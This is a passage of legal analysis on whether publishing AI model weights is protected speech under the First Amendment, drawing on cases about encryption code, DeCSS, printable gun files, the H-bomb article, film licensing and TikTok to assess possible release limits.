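Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that weights are data rather than instructions. The instructions are in the algorithms, which carry out mathematical operations on the weights. In a language model, the weights represent an enormous collection of human writing. Paradis sees no reason why speech should lose protection when it is encoded as numbers, since the pits on a CD and the pulses in a fibre-optic cable also carry speech, though nobody can read them.

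The distinction between data and instructions probably matters less than either side suggests. A player piano's paper roll records music and also controls which notes the piano strikes. The comparison to a CD is more serious but imperfect, because a CD plays back the song somebody recorded, while a language model produces sentences that may appear nowhere in its training text. Paradis concedes that models abstract from their data far more than a music file does, and that they generally do not convey discrete ideas as a sentence does. He answers that the Supreme Court has never required speech to convey a discrete or even intelligible idea, since it protects music. That is a fair point about doctrine, but music differs from model weights in that a composer chooses the notes.

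Paradis finds the human choice earlier, in the selection of training text. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is itself expressive. Paradis argues that developers make similar judgements, and that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would differ starkly from one trained on MSNBC. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) adds the choices developers make later, when they set a model's objectives and limits. He recalls that Google's image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in 2024. People blamed Google, which suggests they attributed the pictures to its decisions.

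Atkinson and colleagues reply that such choices are too general to make the results anyone's message. They argue that a painter's canvas is speech but paint accidentally spilled on paper is not, because nobody meant anything by it. Developers cannot know what a model will write, and companies say that its answers do not represent their views. Atkinson and colleagues also describe models as parrots that understand nothing. That description is less plausible now than when they wrote it, but their point about developers does not depend on it.

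Comparing a model to an accidental spill is a poor match, because a company spends months shaping it. The argument that developers exercise editorial judgement is strong against a law that dictates a model's opinions. Paradis describes Chinese audits that check whether a model expresses the right ideas, and an American version would plainly interfere with that judgement. The argument is much weaker against a rule triggered by a model's ability to break into computer systems, because the developer can keep the model's political or artistic outlook.

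### The rights of listeners

Another argument relies on the First Amendment right to receive information, and it may not require a speaker at all. Barthold rests much of his case on this right, citing *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) among other precedents. Corliss Lamont wanted an issue of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine. A federal law let the post office withhold it as communist propaganda unless he returned a postcard confirming that he wanted it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it limited the reader's First Amendment rights.

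An American who wanted to download a Chinese open-weight model would be in a position similar to Lamont's. The burden on Lamont was tiny, so if weights are like a magazine, even a rule requiring users to register before downloading them might fail. However, *Paxton* has since allowed a state to make adults prove their age before viewing pornography.

Atkinson and colleagues answer that people have a right to receive speech only where there is speech to receive. A person may find meaning in a rock in a public park, but the city can still remove it. Barthold admits that humans produced the propaganda in *Lamont*, but he maintains that a text's effect on its reader is what counts, regardless of its source.

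Taken literally, his rule would cover smoke alarms, which also inform people. The comparison with a rock fails too. If Congress barred chatbots from criticizing the president, it would be controlling what citizens read, whether or not the chatbot meant anything by its words. A judge could hardly dismiss a challenge to that law because there was no speaker. Mark and Scher take a sensible middle position. They argue that the First Amendment protects model outputs as the speech of the person using the tool, even when the tool surprises its user, but does not make the model a speaker with rights of its own.

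Judges have only begun to address the issue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son killed himself following conversations with a bot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides which posts to remove. Barthold objects that Barrett was only raising questions, and he complains that two other courts used her opinion in much the same way in 2025. The Florida case later settled. Conway's ruling is an early decision by one trial judge,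 and it addressed a chatbot's outputs, not the publication of weights.

### Video games and the need for the weights

First Amendment protection for a model's outputs would not necessarily extend to the weights that produce them. Rozenshtein, who opposes general protection for weights, gives the best argument for connecting the two. The Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) that video games are protected speech, and he acknowledges that the government could not ban the sale of a game even though its object code is not protected in itself. If people also have a right to use language models, a ban on distributing weights might violate that right.

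Rozenshtein replies that most people use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude and never need the weights. This argument is weaker than the rest of his essay. A court would not uphold a ban on one game just because shops sold others. A hosted model also gives users less privacy, because the company that runs it can see their questions. Someone with politically dangerous questions may want a model that runs at home. But hosted models do help a regulator under intermediate scrutiny, because they leave people other ways to communicate.

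The Center for Democracy & Technology goes further than the video-game analogy. It accepts that people cannot read weights directly, but calls them "arguably more expressive than encryption software code" because users "read" them by running them through software, which produces a vast range of text or images, much of it expressive. This is probably the best argument for protection, because it distinguishes weights from a purely functional object like a padlock without relying on people being able to read them directly.

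The comparison with video games is also weaker than its supporters need it to be. Designers write a game's scenes, and the story stays on the screen, but a language model can also write a working program or produce text that another program turns into an action, such as a web search. A release limit would usually target those abilities. The comparison is convincing for a model that writes fiction but much less so for one that people download to attack computer systems. Most general-purpose models can do both, so a court would have trouble treating them entirely as speech or entirely as tools.

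### What follows for a release limit

If judges decide that publishing weights is not speech, the First Amendment does not require a regulator to consider less restrictive alternatives, unless users' own speech rights are at stake. Mark and Scher point out that the regulator would still need authority from Congress.

If judges see weights as part speech and part function, *Junger* points to intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the least restrictive means either. This seems the most likely outcome, partly because it lets a judge avoid the hardest question. The judge in Karn's case assumed that the code was speech and upheld the rule anyway. Courts have often upheld limits on software since then. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 Arizona case in which an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software argued that code is speech but failed to get the indictment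 dismissed.

Paradis wants strict scrutiny for any law that targets the size, development or dissemination of language models, because he considers them pure speech. He skips a step, because a law normally must also be content-based to face strict scrutiny. The concerts in *Ward* were fully protected speech, but the volume rule faced only intermediate scrutiny. Paradis compares a limit on a model's size to a limit on an image's resolution, but a resolution limit looks much more like the volume rule than like censorship.

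A rule that targets dangerous models more precisely is therefore more likely to trigger the least restrictive means requirement. A threshold based on the computing power used in training, which California's SB 1047 used in part, looks content-neutral, but it is a crude measure of danger and would catch harmless models. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons measures the danger more directly, but even Mark and Scher, who favour such tests, accept that a court might call them content-based.

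Paradis limits his argument to language models and assumes that a model trained on protein folding would get only the protection that scientific data receive. A government worried about biological weapons could therefore restrict such a model without having to rebut his argument.

A licensing rule can also fail for lack of procedural safeguards, as the export rules did in *Bernstein*, even if it is content-neutral. Mark and Scher list four safeguards for a scheme that restrains speech in advance: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. The encryption rules had a vague standard, no final deadline and no judicial review. A regulator could correct all of these defects without considering any less restrictive alternative. A developer challenging the rules would not need to propose one either, since any one of the defects could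 be enough to win.

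## The DVD and gun-file cases on code that does something

The court in *Junger* said that judges should consider what code does when they weigh a restriction on it, but it sent the case back without weighing the restriction at issue. The next year, a federal appeals court in New York weighed a restriction on a program that unlocked DVDs, using a test from a Supreme Court case about a man who burned his draft card.

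### The draft-card test

*United States v. O'Brien* (1968) began when David O'Brien burned his draft registration card in protest on the steps of a Boston courthouse. Congress had made it a crime the year before the protest to knowingly destroy a draft card. O'Brien argued that burning the card was symbolic speech. The Supreme Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice Earl Warren, assumed that the act might contain some speech but upheld his conviction.

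Warren wrote that when an act combines speech with something else, the government may regulate the non-speech part on four conditions. The government must have the constitutional power to make the rule. The rule must further an important or substantial interest, and that interest must be unrelated to suppressing expression. The incidental restriction on speech must be "no greater than is essential" to further the interest.

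Warren applied the last condition more loosely than the least restrictive means requirement it resembles. He said he could see no alternative that would protect draft cards more precisely, but he did not look hard for one. Draft regulations already required men to carry their cards at all times, and an appeals court had concluded that the new law therefore served no valid purpose. Warren replied that Congress may protect one interest in several overlapping ways. Under strict scrutiny, a government could not have dismissed an existing measure so easily. The Court later relaxed the condition's wording too, in *Ward*.

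Warren limited the test to cases where the harm does not come from the message. He contrasted O'Brien's conviction with an old California law that punished people for what they communicated by displaying a flag to show opposition to organized government. Justice John Harlan wrote separately that he would still hear a free-speech claim if an incidental restriction kept a speaker from reaching any significant audience, but noted that O'Brien had many other ways to oppose the war.

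### A program that unlocked DVDs

Film studios began selling movies on DVD in 1997. They scrambled the discs with an encryption system called CSS so that only licensed players could play them. In September 1999, a Norwegian teenager named Jon Johansen and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player and used them to write DeCSS, a program that saved an unscrambled copy of a film to a computer. Johansen was apparently trying to make a DVD player for the Linux operating system, which had no licensed one.

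Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers called *2600*, posted the program on the magazine's website that November with an article about how it worked. He later testified that journalists have to show their evidence. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which bans distributing tools designed mainly to get around such locks. After a trial, Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to sites that offered it.

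In *Universal City Studios Inc. v. Corley*, Judge Newman (2001) upheld both parts of the order for a unanimous appeals court, although he agreed with Corley that code can be speech. He included object code, because the evidence showed that experienced programmers could read it. He said a novel written in 0s and 1s would have the same protection as one in English. In response to Orin Kerr's padlock argument, Newman said that a padlock and a program can both convey information, but only the program does so in a notation that people understand. This response is of little use to a developer defending model weights, because people can't read weights the way they read code.

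Newman then separated what a programmer could learn from DeCSS from what it made a computer do. A program can do its work at the click of a mouse, without anyone having to understand it and decide to follow it, as a cook must with a recipe. The DMCA applied to DeCSS only because the program could make a computer unscramble a film, so Newman classed the ban as content-neutral. He compared it to a law against skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be neutral even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

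A regulator defending a release limit would want to use this reasoning. It fits a model that can break into computer systems by itself. It fits less well if officials fear that a model will explain to someone how to grow a dangerous virus, because that person must read the explanation, understand it and act on it. The harm would then come from what the model communicates, and Warren excluded such cases from the *O'Brien* test.

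Newman also recognized that his distinction might not last. In a footnote, he mentioned rudimentary programs that turned English descriptions into source code and predicted that computers would increasingly be able to carry out instructions written for people. AI models now do this routinely. A clear English description can therefore be almost as functional as the program it describes, but Newman regarded such descriptions as plainly protected.

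### Instant copying and the alternatives Corley did not prove

Judges are usually reluctant to restrict speech just because a listener might misuse it later. Kaplan explained why DeCSS was different, in a passage Newman quoted at length. Someone who pirated books once needed a printing press, and the publisher could trace the copies back to the press and shut it down. Anyone who received DeCSS could pass on perfect copies of the films and of the program itself, so the number of copies could grow exponentially. Kaplan thought it only rational to assume that people would use such a program once it was released. The speed of copying therefore helped justify both the lighter scrutiny and the ban.

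Kaplan had only thin, indirect evidence of actual piracy, such as a sharp rise in advertisements for pirated DVDs after the program appeared. Sending a film could take up to six hours even on fast university networks, but he relied partly on the expectation that connections would improve, which they did.

Newman considered several alternatives to the ban. He conceded that it was "not absolutely necessary", because Congress could have punished the people who copied films illegally and left the program alone. But he wrote that a content-neutral rule "need not employ the least restrictive means". He also noted that Corley had not suggested a way to publish what programmers could learn from DeCSS without giving everyone a working tool.

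Some outside supporters of Corley suggested that Congress might have treated DVDs as it treated digital audio recorders in a 1992 law, which required the recorders to let people copy a recording but not copy that copy. Newman replied that Corley had presented no evidence that this was feasible for films sent over the internet. He wrote that even if the government carried the overall burden of proof, a challenger must produce enough evidence to put in dispute whether a less restrictive technology is currently available.

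This is nearly the reverse of *Playboy*, where the government lost because it could not prove that an improved but untried opt-out would fail. If a court followed *Corley*, a developer would need test results to support a claim that safeguards trained into the weights would work as well as a ban. Good results still might not be enough, because the ban could survive even if a milder measure existed.

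The lighter test still had some effect on the order against linking. Kaplan worried that website owners would stop linking to useful pages for fear that they contained DeCSS. He required clear and convincing evidence that a person knew the program was on the linked site, knew that it was unlawful to offer it, and made the link to spread it. Newman upheld the order without deciding whether the Constitution required so strict a standard. A release limit that also covered links to copied weights would raise the same concern about discouraging useful links.

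### The State Department and the printable pistol

The next important dispute concerned files for 3D printers, which build objects from digital designs. In 2012, Defense Distributed, a Texas organization that promotes access to guns, began posting designs for firearm parts, and later for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. In May 2013, the State Department told the group to take the files down. Officials treated posting them online as an export of technical data about weapons, much as they had treated Bernstein's encryption code.

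The group complied and asked which files needed approval. The department took almost two years to answer. According to Lawfare, it decided that its rules covered six of the original files and several new ones. In 2015, Defense Distributed sued with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let them post files while the case continued. The trial judge refused because he thought national security outweighed the group's interest, and he added that the group would probably lose under intermediate scrutiny.

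Judge Davis (2016), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, upheld the refusal of a preliminary injunction for a 2–1 majority of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. He reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would deprive the group of its rights until it won the case, whereas wrongly granting it would let the group post new files that "would remain online essentially forever" on foreign websites, where a later government victory could not remove them.

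Davis took no position on whether the files were speech, which level of scrutiny applied, or whether the export rules were an unlawful prior restraint. His reasoning concerns what should happen while a court decides the case, and it is persuasive on that question. It would support a limit on releasing model weights even more clearly, because a developer that won an injunction and published the weights could not take them back if it later lost.

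But Davis gave too little attention to the harm caused by waiting. The "temporary" loss had already lasted more than three years. A delay of that length would be worse for an AI developer than for a gun designer, because a new model would be obsolete before the court ruled. The permanence of a release also doesn't show how much harm it will do. When the Fifth Circuit refused to rehear *Defense Distributed v. United States*, Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, objecting that the earlier majority had relied on a "mere assertion" of a national security interest.

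### Jones's case for strict scrutiny

Judge Edith Jones, who dissented from Davis's ruling, thought the majority had avoided the real issue. She considered the export rules content-based because they applied to files about firearms but not to files about jewellery or kitchen supplies. She also rejected the government's claim that the gun files worked "at the push of a button". To make a Liberator, a person needed more software, a printer, materials and some skill, for instance to treat certain parts with acetone. She concluded that the files differed from blueprints only in degree.

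An AI developer could make a similar argument, since weights do nothing without other software and, for the largest models, a lot of expensive hardware. But once someone has set up the equipment, the model works without the user having to understand the weights, and in this respect it resembles DeCSS more than a blueprint.

Jones relied on a 2015 decision about a town's sign rules, in which the Supreme Court said that a law can be content-based if it defines speech "by its function or purpose". A broad reading of that sentence would undermine *Corley*. The Court rejected that reading in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), a case about billboards, so the argument is weaker now than when Jones made it.

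Jones accepted that controlling arms exports was a compelling interest but found the approval rule "significantly overinclusive". It could require a hobbyist to get permission before discussing gun construction online, just because a foreigner might read the post. The scheme also had procedural faults seen in the encryption cases, including slow decisions and limits on judicial review. The rule's breadth was enough for Jones to reject it, so she did not need to compare it with a particular milder alternative.

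The government had proposed a narrower arrangement, telling the court that the group could post the files if it checked visitors' citizenship or otherwise kept foreigners from downloading them. Jones called this "ludicrous" because people can easily give false information online. That is a fair criticism of the government's attempt to make its rule look modest, but it would also weaken any developer's claim that screening downloaders is as effective as a ban.

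### New Jersey and purely functional code

Certpool's *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* records that the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. In 2018, the State Department settled the case and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish its files, so no appeals court ruled on whether the federal restriction was constitutional.

New Jersey's attorney general then ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing the files for the state's residents, according to the law-journal article *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). In November 2018, the state's legislature made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey, except a registered or licensed gun manufacturer, digital files that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed has published its files online again since 2020, but it screens visitors and excludes anyone outside the United States, as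 well as New Jersey residents who don't have a federal firearms licence.

The parties spent years arguing over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. In February 2026, a unanimous Third Circuit addressed the free-speech claim in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026). Judge Krause agreed with earlier courts that code can be speech, but held that the First Amendment does not cover "purely functional code", meaning code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas.

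Krause listed what judges should look at:

- the technical form of the code, such as source code or object code
- how its writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating, and with whom or what
- whether its purpose is to do something, express something or both
- what it communicates, if anything

She criticized *Junger* for protecting all source code merely because people could use it to communicate. She rejected that court's analogy with a musical score, since writing a score does not enable it to perform a purely inexpressive task. She thought a closer comparison was aeronautical charts, which another court had treated as technical products, like a compass, even though they convey information. She also pointed out that the government can ban distributing ransomware without violating a programmer's freedom of speech.

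The Third Circuit did not decide whether printable gun files are purely functional. The group's complaint mostly listed file formats and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value. The trial judge had invited the group to revise the complaint to explain what the files did and what ideas they conveyed, but the group declined. The Third Circuit therefore upheld the dismissal without choosing a level of scrutiny or considering any less restrictive alternative.

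Interested parties have read more into the ruling than it contains. The title of the New York Law Journal's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026) suggests that the court approved the New Jersey law on the merits. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blamed the loss largely on "legal technicalities". The foundation is closer to right about the gun files, but requiring the publisher to show that they are expressive is more than a technicality.

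The technical form of weights would count against an AI developer's claim to protection. But Krause's attention to how a *user* interacts with code could help the developer, because people use language models to write essays, stories and political arguments. A complaint that described these uses in detail might succeed where the gun group's general assertions failed. Such a complaint would be harder to write for a model built only to find weaknesses in software.

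Krause also rejected the claim that "may be used" was too vague for a criminal law. The phrase applied to a narrow class of digital design files, and a court could establish as a matter of fact whether a file can program a printer to make a gun. The same words would be much less precise in a limit on model releases, because a general-purpose model may be used for almost anything. A regulator would need to specify a capability and a way to measure it.

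The Supreme Court may still review the ruling. The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In its August petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asked whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with additional signs of expressiveness. Edwards (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* that the Court directed New Jersey to respond. If the justices take the case, their answer could also determine how lower courts treat model weights.

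### The files that circulated anyway

Newman and Davis both let a restriction on working files stand, and neither made the government rule out every milder measure. Newman justified intermediate scrutiny and the ban itself partly on the ground that nobody could recall the files. Davis used that fact only to decide who should bear the risk of error during a lawsuit, so his opinion is weaker support for a permanent release limit.

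In each dispute, however, the files had already spread. Hundreds of websites offered DeCSS by around the end of 1999, and some ignored the studios' demands to remove it. It was still widely available when Newman upheld the order against Corley. Jones noted that people had downloaded the Liberator files hundreds of thousands of times, and that copies remained on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, more than three years after the State Department's letter. By then, designs for printable six- and eight-shot handguns were online too. *The Right to Share Arms?*, another law-journal piece, ridiculed the national security argument because the files were already so easy to find.

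Davis answered that the case also concerned files the group had not yet released, including instructions for milling a metal part of an AR-15 rifle. He wrote that the world was "not yet awash with the ability to make untraceable firearms" without technical skill. This is a good reason to stop a first publication, but it doesn't show that removing the Liberator from one website kept anyone from getting it. Files stay available once they are released, which makes a first release so serious and a later ban much less useful.

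A government can fairly easily meet intermediate scrutiny despite this evidence. It has to show that its interest would be served less well without the rule, and taking down a prominent copy probably deters some people. Kaplan also hoped that his decision would discourage others from posting DeCSS. Newman did not ask how many people had failed to find the program because Corley removed it, and neither he nor Davis had the figures to answer that question.

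Under strict scrutiny, that number could decide the case. The more copies a ban leaves in circulation, the easier it is for a milder measure to be as effective as the ban, just as COPA was easier to match because it could not reach foreign websites. If copies were so common that a ban kept a model from only one in twenty of the people who wanted to misuse it, a milder measure that stopped one in twenty would be equally effective.

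## The hydrogen bomb article, TikTok and claims of national security

The DeCSS and Liberator files had already spread by the time judges ruled on them. A government would need a prior restraint to keep a model's weights from spreading the same way, and it would almost certainly ask for the national security exception that judges have occasionally made.

### Troopships and the Pentagon Papers

Jay Near published *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters and regularly attacked Jews. A judge closed it under a Minnesota law that let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). The Court described preventing "previous restraints upon publication" as the chief purpose of the constitutional guarantee of a free press,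 in a line that Mark and Scher quote. The officials could still sue Near for libel after he published.

The Court left room for a few exceptions. Its best-known example was a newspaper that wanted to print the sailing dates of troopships during a war. An enemy who learns the date can sink the ship, and punishing the editor afterward would not prevent the deaths.

In 1971, the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government asked the courts to stop them and lost, 6–3, in *New York Times v. United States*. The justices in the majority agreed on little beyond the result. Justice Hugo Black thought the press must be free to publish news "without censorship, injunctions, or prior restraints". Macmillan's textbook chapter *The Evolution of Censorship* mistakes his opinion for the majority's.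 Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed an injunction if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, though Mark and Scher treat his test as the Court's own.

Several justices also thought it mattered that Congress had never authorized courts to stop newspapers from printing secrets of this kind.

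### The hydrogen bomb article

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress authorized courts to stop anyone from disclosing "restricted data" at the government's request. Restricted data includes information about the design of nuclear weapons. Such information is "born secret", which means the law restricts it as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a classified document.

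Howard Morland, a freelance writer who campaigned against nuclear weapons, used public sources and interviews to piece together how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his account in 1979 as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". An editor sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check the technical parts. Officials offered to rewrite the article without the restricted data, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, but the magazine refused.

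The government then went to court, arguing that the article would help foreign countries build hydrogen bombs sooner. On March 9, Judge Warren issued a temporary order against disclosing any restricted data in the article (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). In statements collected in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, scientists wrote that independent experts might well conclude that many competent scientists could work out the design from public documents. One expert counted just eleven lines in the manuscript that described the basic "secret".

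The newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* describes Warren's last-minute plea for the magazine to leave out the secret material voluntarily. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. An encyclopedia of First Amendment cases published by Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU) quotes him as seeing "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details for a debate about nuclear policy. He held that the case fell within the exception in *Near* and also met Stewart's test.

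Warren then said that wrongly stopping the magazine would "seriously infringe cherished First Amendment rights", while wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (quoted in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*).

This comparison leaves out how likely the second outcome was. About 4.4 billion people were alive in 1979. If publishing the article raised the chance of killing all of them by one in a million, the expected deaths would have been about 4,400, which is a strong reason to stop it. If it raised the chance by one in a trillion, the expected deaths would have been far less than one. Warren gave no estimate, and without one, his reasoning would let a judge suppress almost anything with a conceivable link to nuclear war. A court considering a release limit would also lack the estimate it needed, which is the marginal risk of the release.

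Warren's reasoning is better as an argument for a short delay, because a magazine can print an article a few months late but can't take a secret back from foreign weapons laboratories. Davis relied on much the same asymmetry in the gun-file case. Warren's order was also fairly narrow, since the magazine could have cut the technical passages and published Morland's political argument immediately. A developer can't remove a dangerous ability from finished model weights with a comparable cut.

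### How the case collapsed

Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, explained that summer how hard the secret was to keep. In a talk recorded by MPR (1979), a public radio network, he said that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to public libraries for a week and then printed the resulting article on thermonuclear weapons. The magazine offered that article as evidence in its appeal, but the court's order barred Knoll from telling his audience whether it was accurate.

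In September another Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb's design. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days. No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right, so his decision doesn't bind other judges.

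*Progressive* is the best American precedent for an emergency order against publishing weights, but it also shows how such an order can fail. The injunction bound only one magazine, and others could still work out the physics themselves. Weights are easier to keep secret because nobody can reconstruct them from library research, but another company can train a comparable model and publish that instead.

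Withholding information can work even when others could discover it themselves. Mark and Scher recount that around 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard held back several papers on nuclear research. One contained measurements showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. The Americans were lucky that the Germans made a mistake, but a delay can be valuable even if it only gives a rival more time to make a mistake. The physicists' restraint was also voluntary, which made it milder than any court order.

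Mark and Scher argue that in *Progressive* the government could point to what hydrogen bombs had already done, whereas in September 2025 it had no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI. They therefore expect a ban on publishing AI research to survive only with hard evidence of danger. They are more optimistic about licensing model releases.

### What a licensing scheme owes the applicant

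The rules for licensing speech come largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that the censors would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the licensing procedure was unconstitutional.

Maryland could require cinemas to submit films in advance, but its law left exhibitors to challenge a refusal in court and set no deadline for the court's decision. The justices worried that exhibitors would give up rather than pay for a long lawsuit, and that officials employed to censor films would be less sensitive to free speech than a judge. They required the censor to grant a licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. Any restraint before the court ruled had to be brief, the ruling had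 to come promptly, and the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected.

Mark and Scher believe an approval scheme for AI models could meet these requirements and the separate requirement of clear standards. To show that the scheme targets specific risks, they suggest drawing on the capability thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish in their safety policies.

Their proposal does not resolve who should bear the burden of proof. They base it on the approval of drugs and aircraft, where a company must show that its product is safe, but *Freedman* puts the burden on the government. Inconclusive tests would keep a new model private under the first rule and allow its release under the second. A workable compromise might require the developer to run specified tests and hand over the results. The agency would then have a fixed number of days to show that the model crossed a published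 threshold. Regulators would get the information they needed, but any remaining doubt would favour publication, which is hard to accept if the possible harm is catastrophic.

Deadlines are a smaller problem. A censor can watch a film in two hours, while testing a large model may take weeks, so a judge would probably tolerate a longer review period if the law set it in advance. An agency that needed still more time could ask a court to extend the restraint, but it could not leave the application undecided, as the State Department did for almost two years with the gun files.

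According to Mark and Scher, a content-neutral scheme needs none of these safeguards. They cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large gatherings in parks, but they overstate the ruling. The Court excused the city from *Freedman*'s specific procedures but still required standards clear enough to guide officials and let a judge review their decisions. A note in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), a summary of the same project, calls the analysis a starting point.

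Vagle's advice to build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme seems sound, since a court could strike down the whole scheme if the regulator guesses wrong about whether the First Amendment protects weights. Even Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which is sceptical of treating models as speech, accepts that some laws regulating models could be unconstitutional.

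Clear standards would be the easiest safeguard to provide, but the federal government had not published any by October 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system based on a framework that the Trump administration had not released, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Developers who haven't seen the standards would also find it hard to show that officials had departed from them.

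### Predictions about terrorism

*Freedman* determines who must prove the danger, but not how much evidence is enough. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court accepted very little evidence. An American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party and Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers how to resolve conflicts peacefully through international law. The government had designated both as terrorist organizations, and a federal statute banned "material support" for such organizations, including training.

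The Court recognized that the law restricted speech because of its content and said it was applying a more demanding standard than the *O'Brien* test, but it still upheld the law. The government argued that any help could free up resources for violence. For example, a group that received free legal training could spend the money it saved on attacks. The government also predicted that terrorists would use negotiations to buy time. The majority deferred to these judgements without requiring proof that the training would contribute to a particular attack. In dissent, Justice Breyer objected that the government had little evidence that peaceful training would have these effects.

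Mark and Scher see a close parallel with open weights. A capable model could reduce the money and expertise a terrorist group needs, just as free training might, and the government would not have to predict a specific attack. They think judges would accept this reasoning more readily for biological weapons than for the risk of humans losing control of AI, which may seem too abstract.

The parallel has a serious weakness, because the statute applied to people who worked with a terrorist group or under its direction and left them free to speak independently. The Court expressly declined to say that a limit on independent speech would be constitutional, even if the speech benefited terrorists. A developer who posts weights for everyone is acting independently in this sense. *Humanitarian Law Project* therefore helps a regulator show that a danger is real but gives much less support to a ban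 on publication.

### Sidewalks outside clinics

In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court required much more evidence about milder measures, although it applied only intermediate scrutiny. Massachusetts had made it a crime for most people to stand within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance. Eleanor McCullen wanted to talk quietly with women there about alternatives to abortion. All nine justices found the law unconstitutional.

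The majority considered the law content-neutral and accepted the state's interest in keeping entrances clear. But most of the evidence of crowding came from one Boston clinic on Saturday mornings. Massachusetts could already have asked a judge for orders against repeat offenders or prosecuted people who blocked doors, but it could not cite one such prosecution in at least 17 years. Other places had managed the problem without closing off the sidewalk.

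The Court held that the state had to show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail, not just that the buffer zone was easier to enforce. This is close to the burden in *Ashcroft*. The main difference is that the state has to rule out only *substantially* milder measures, so a judge can ignore an alternative that is just slightly better for speakers.

### The forced sale of TikTok

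In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court was far more lenient toward the government. TikTok, a video platform with more than 170 million American users, belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. Congress feared that the Chinese government could order ByteDance to hand over data about those users. In 2024 it passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok the following January unless ByteDance sold it.

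The justices upheld the law without dissent. They assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They found the law content-neutral because the concern about data collection had nothing to do with what people posted, so they applied intermediate scrutiny. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the company for spying because China had better ways to get the data. The Court answered that it owed "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress". It found it sufficient that the record showed China had spent years collecting data on Americans, even if China had not yet obtained any from TikTok.

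TikTok proposed several alternatives, including warnings to users, limits on data sharing and a security agreement it had negotiated with the government. The Court did not examine whether each would have worked. It wrote that the government had "latitude" in choosing a solution and, unlike Massachusetts in *McCullen*, had not ignored "less restrictive approaches already proven effective". A developer who relied on that exception would need a safeguard that had already worked somewhere, not just a promising proposal.

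Justice Neil Gorsuch, who had serious doubts that the law was content-neutral, examined some alternatives in a separate opinion. He reasoned that a warning to users would not protect people whose names and photos were in a user's phone contacts. A ban on sending data abroad would not deter Chinese agents, who had no reason to fear American penalties, and investigators might never notice a violation because TikTok's software was so complex. He also gave weight to the years of negotiation before the law.

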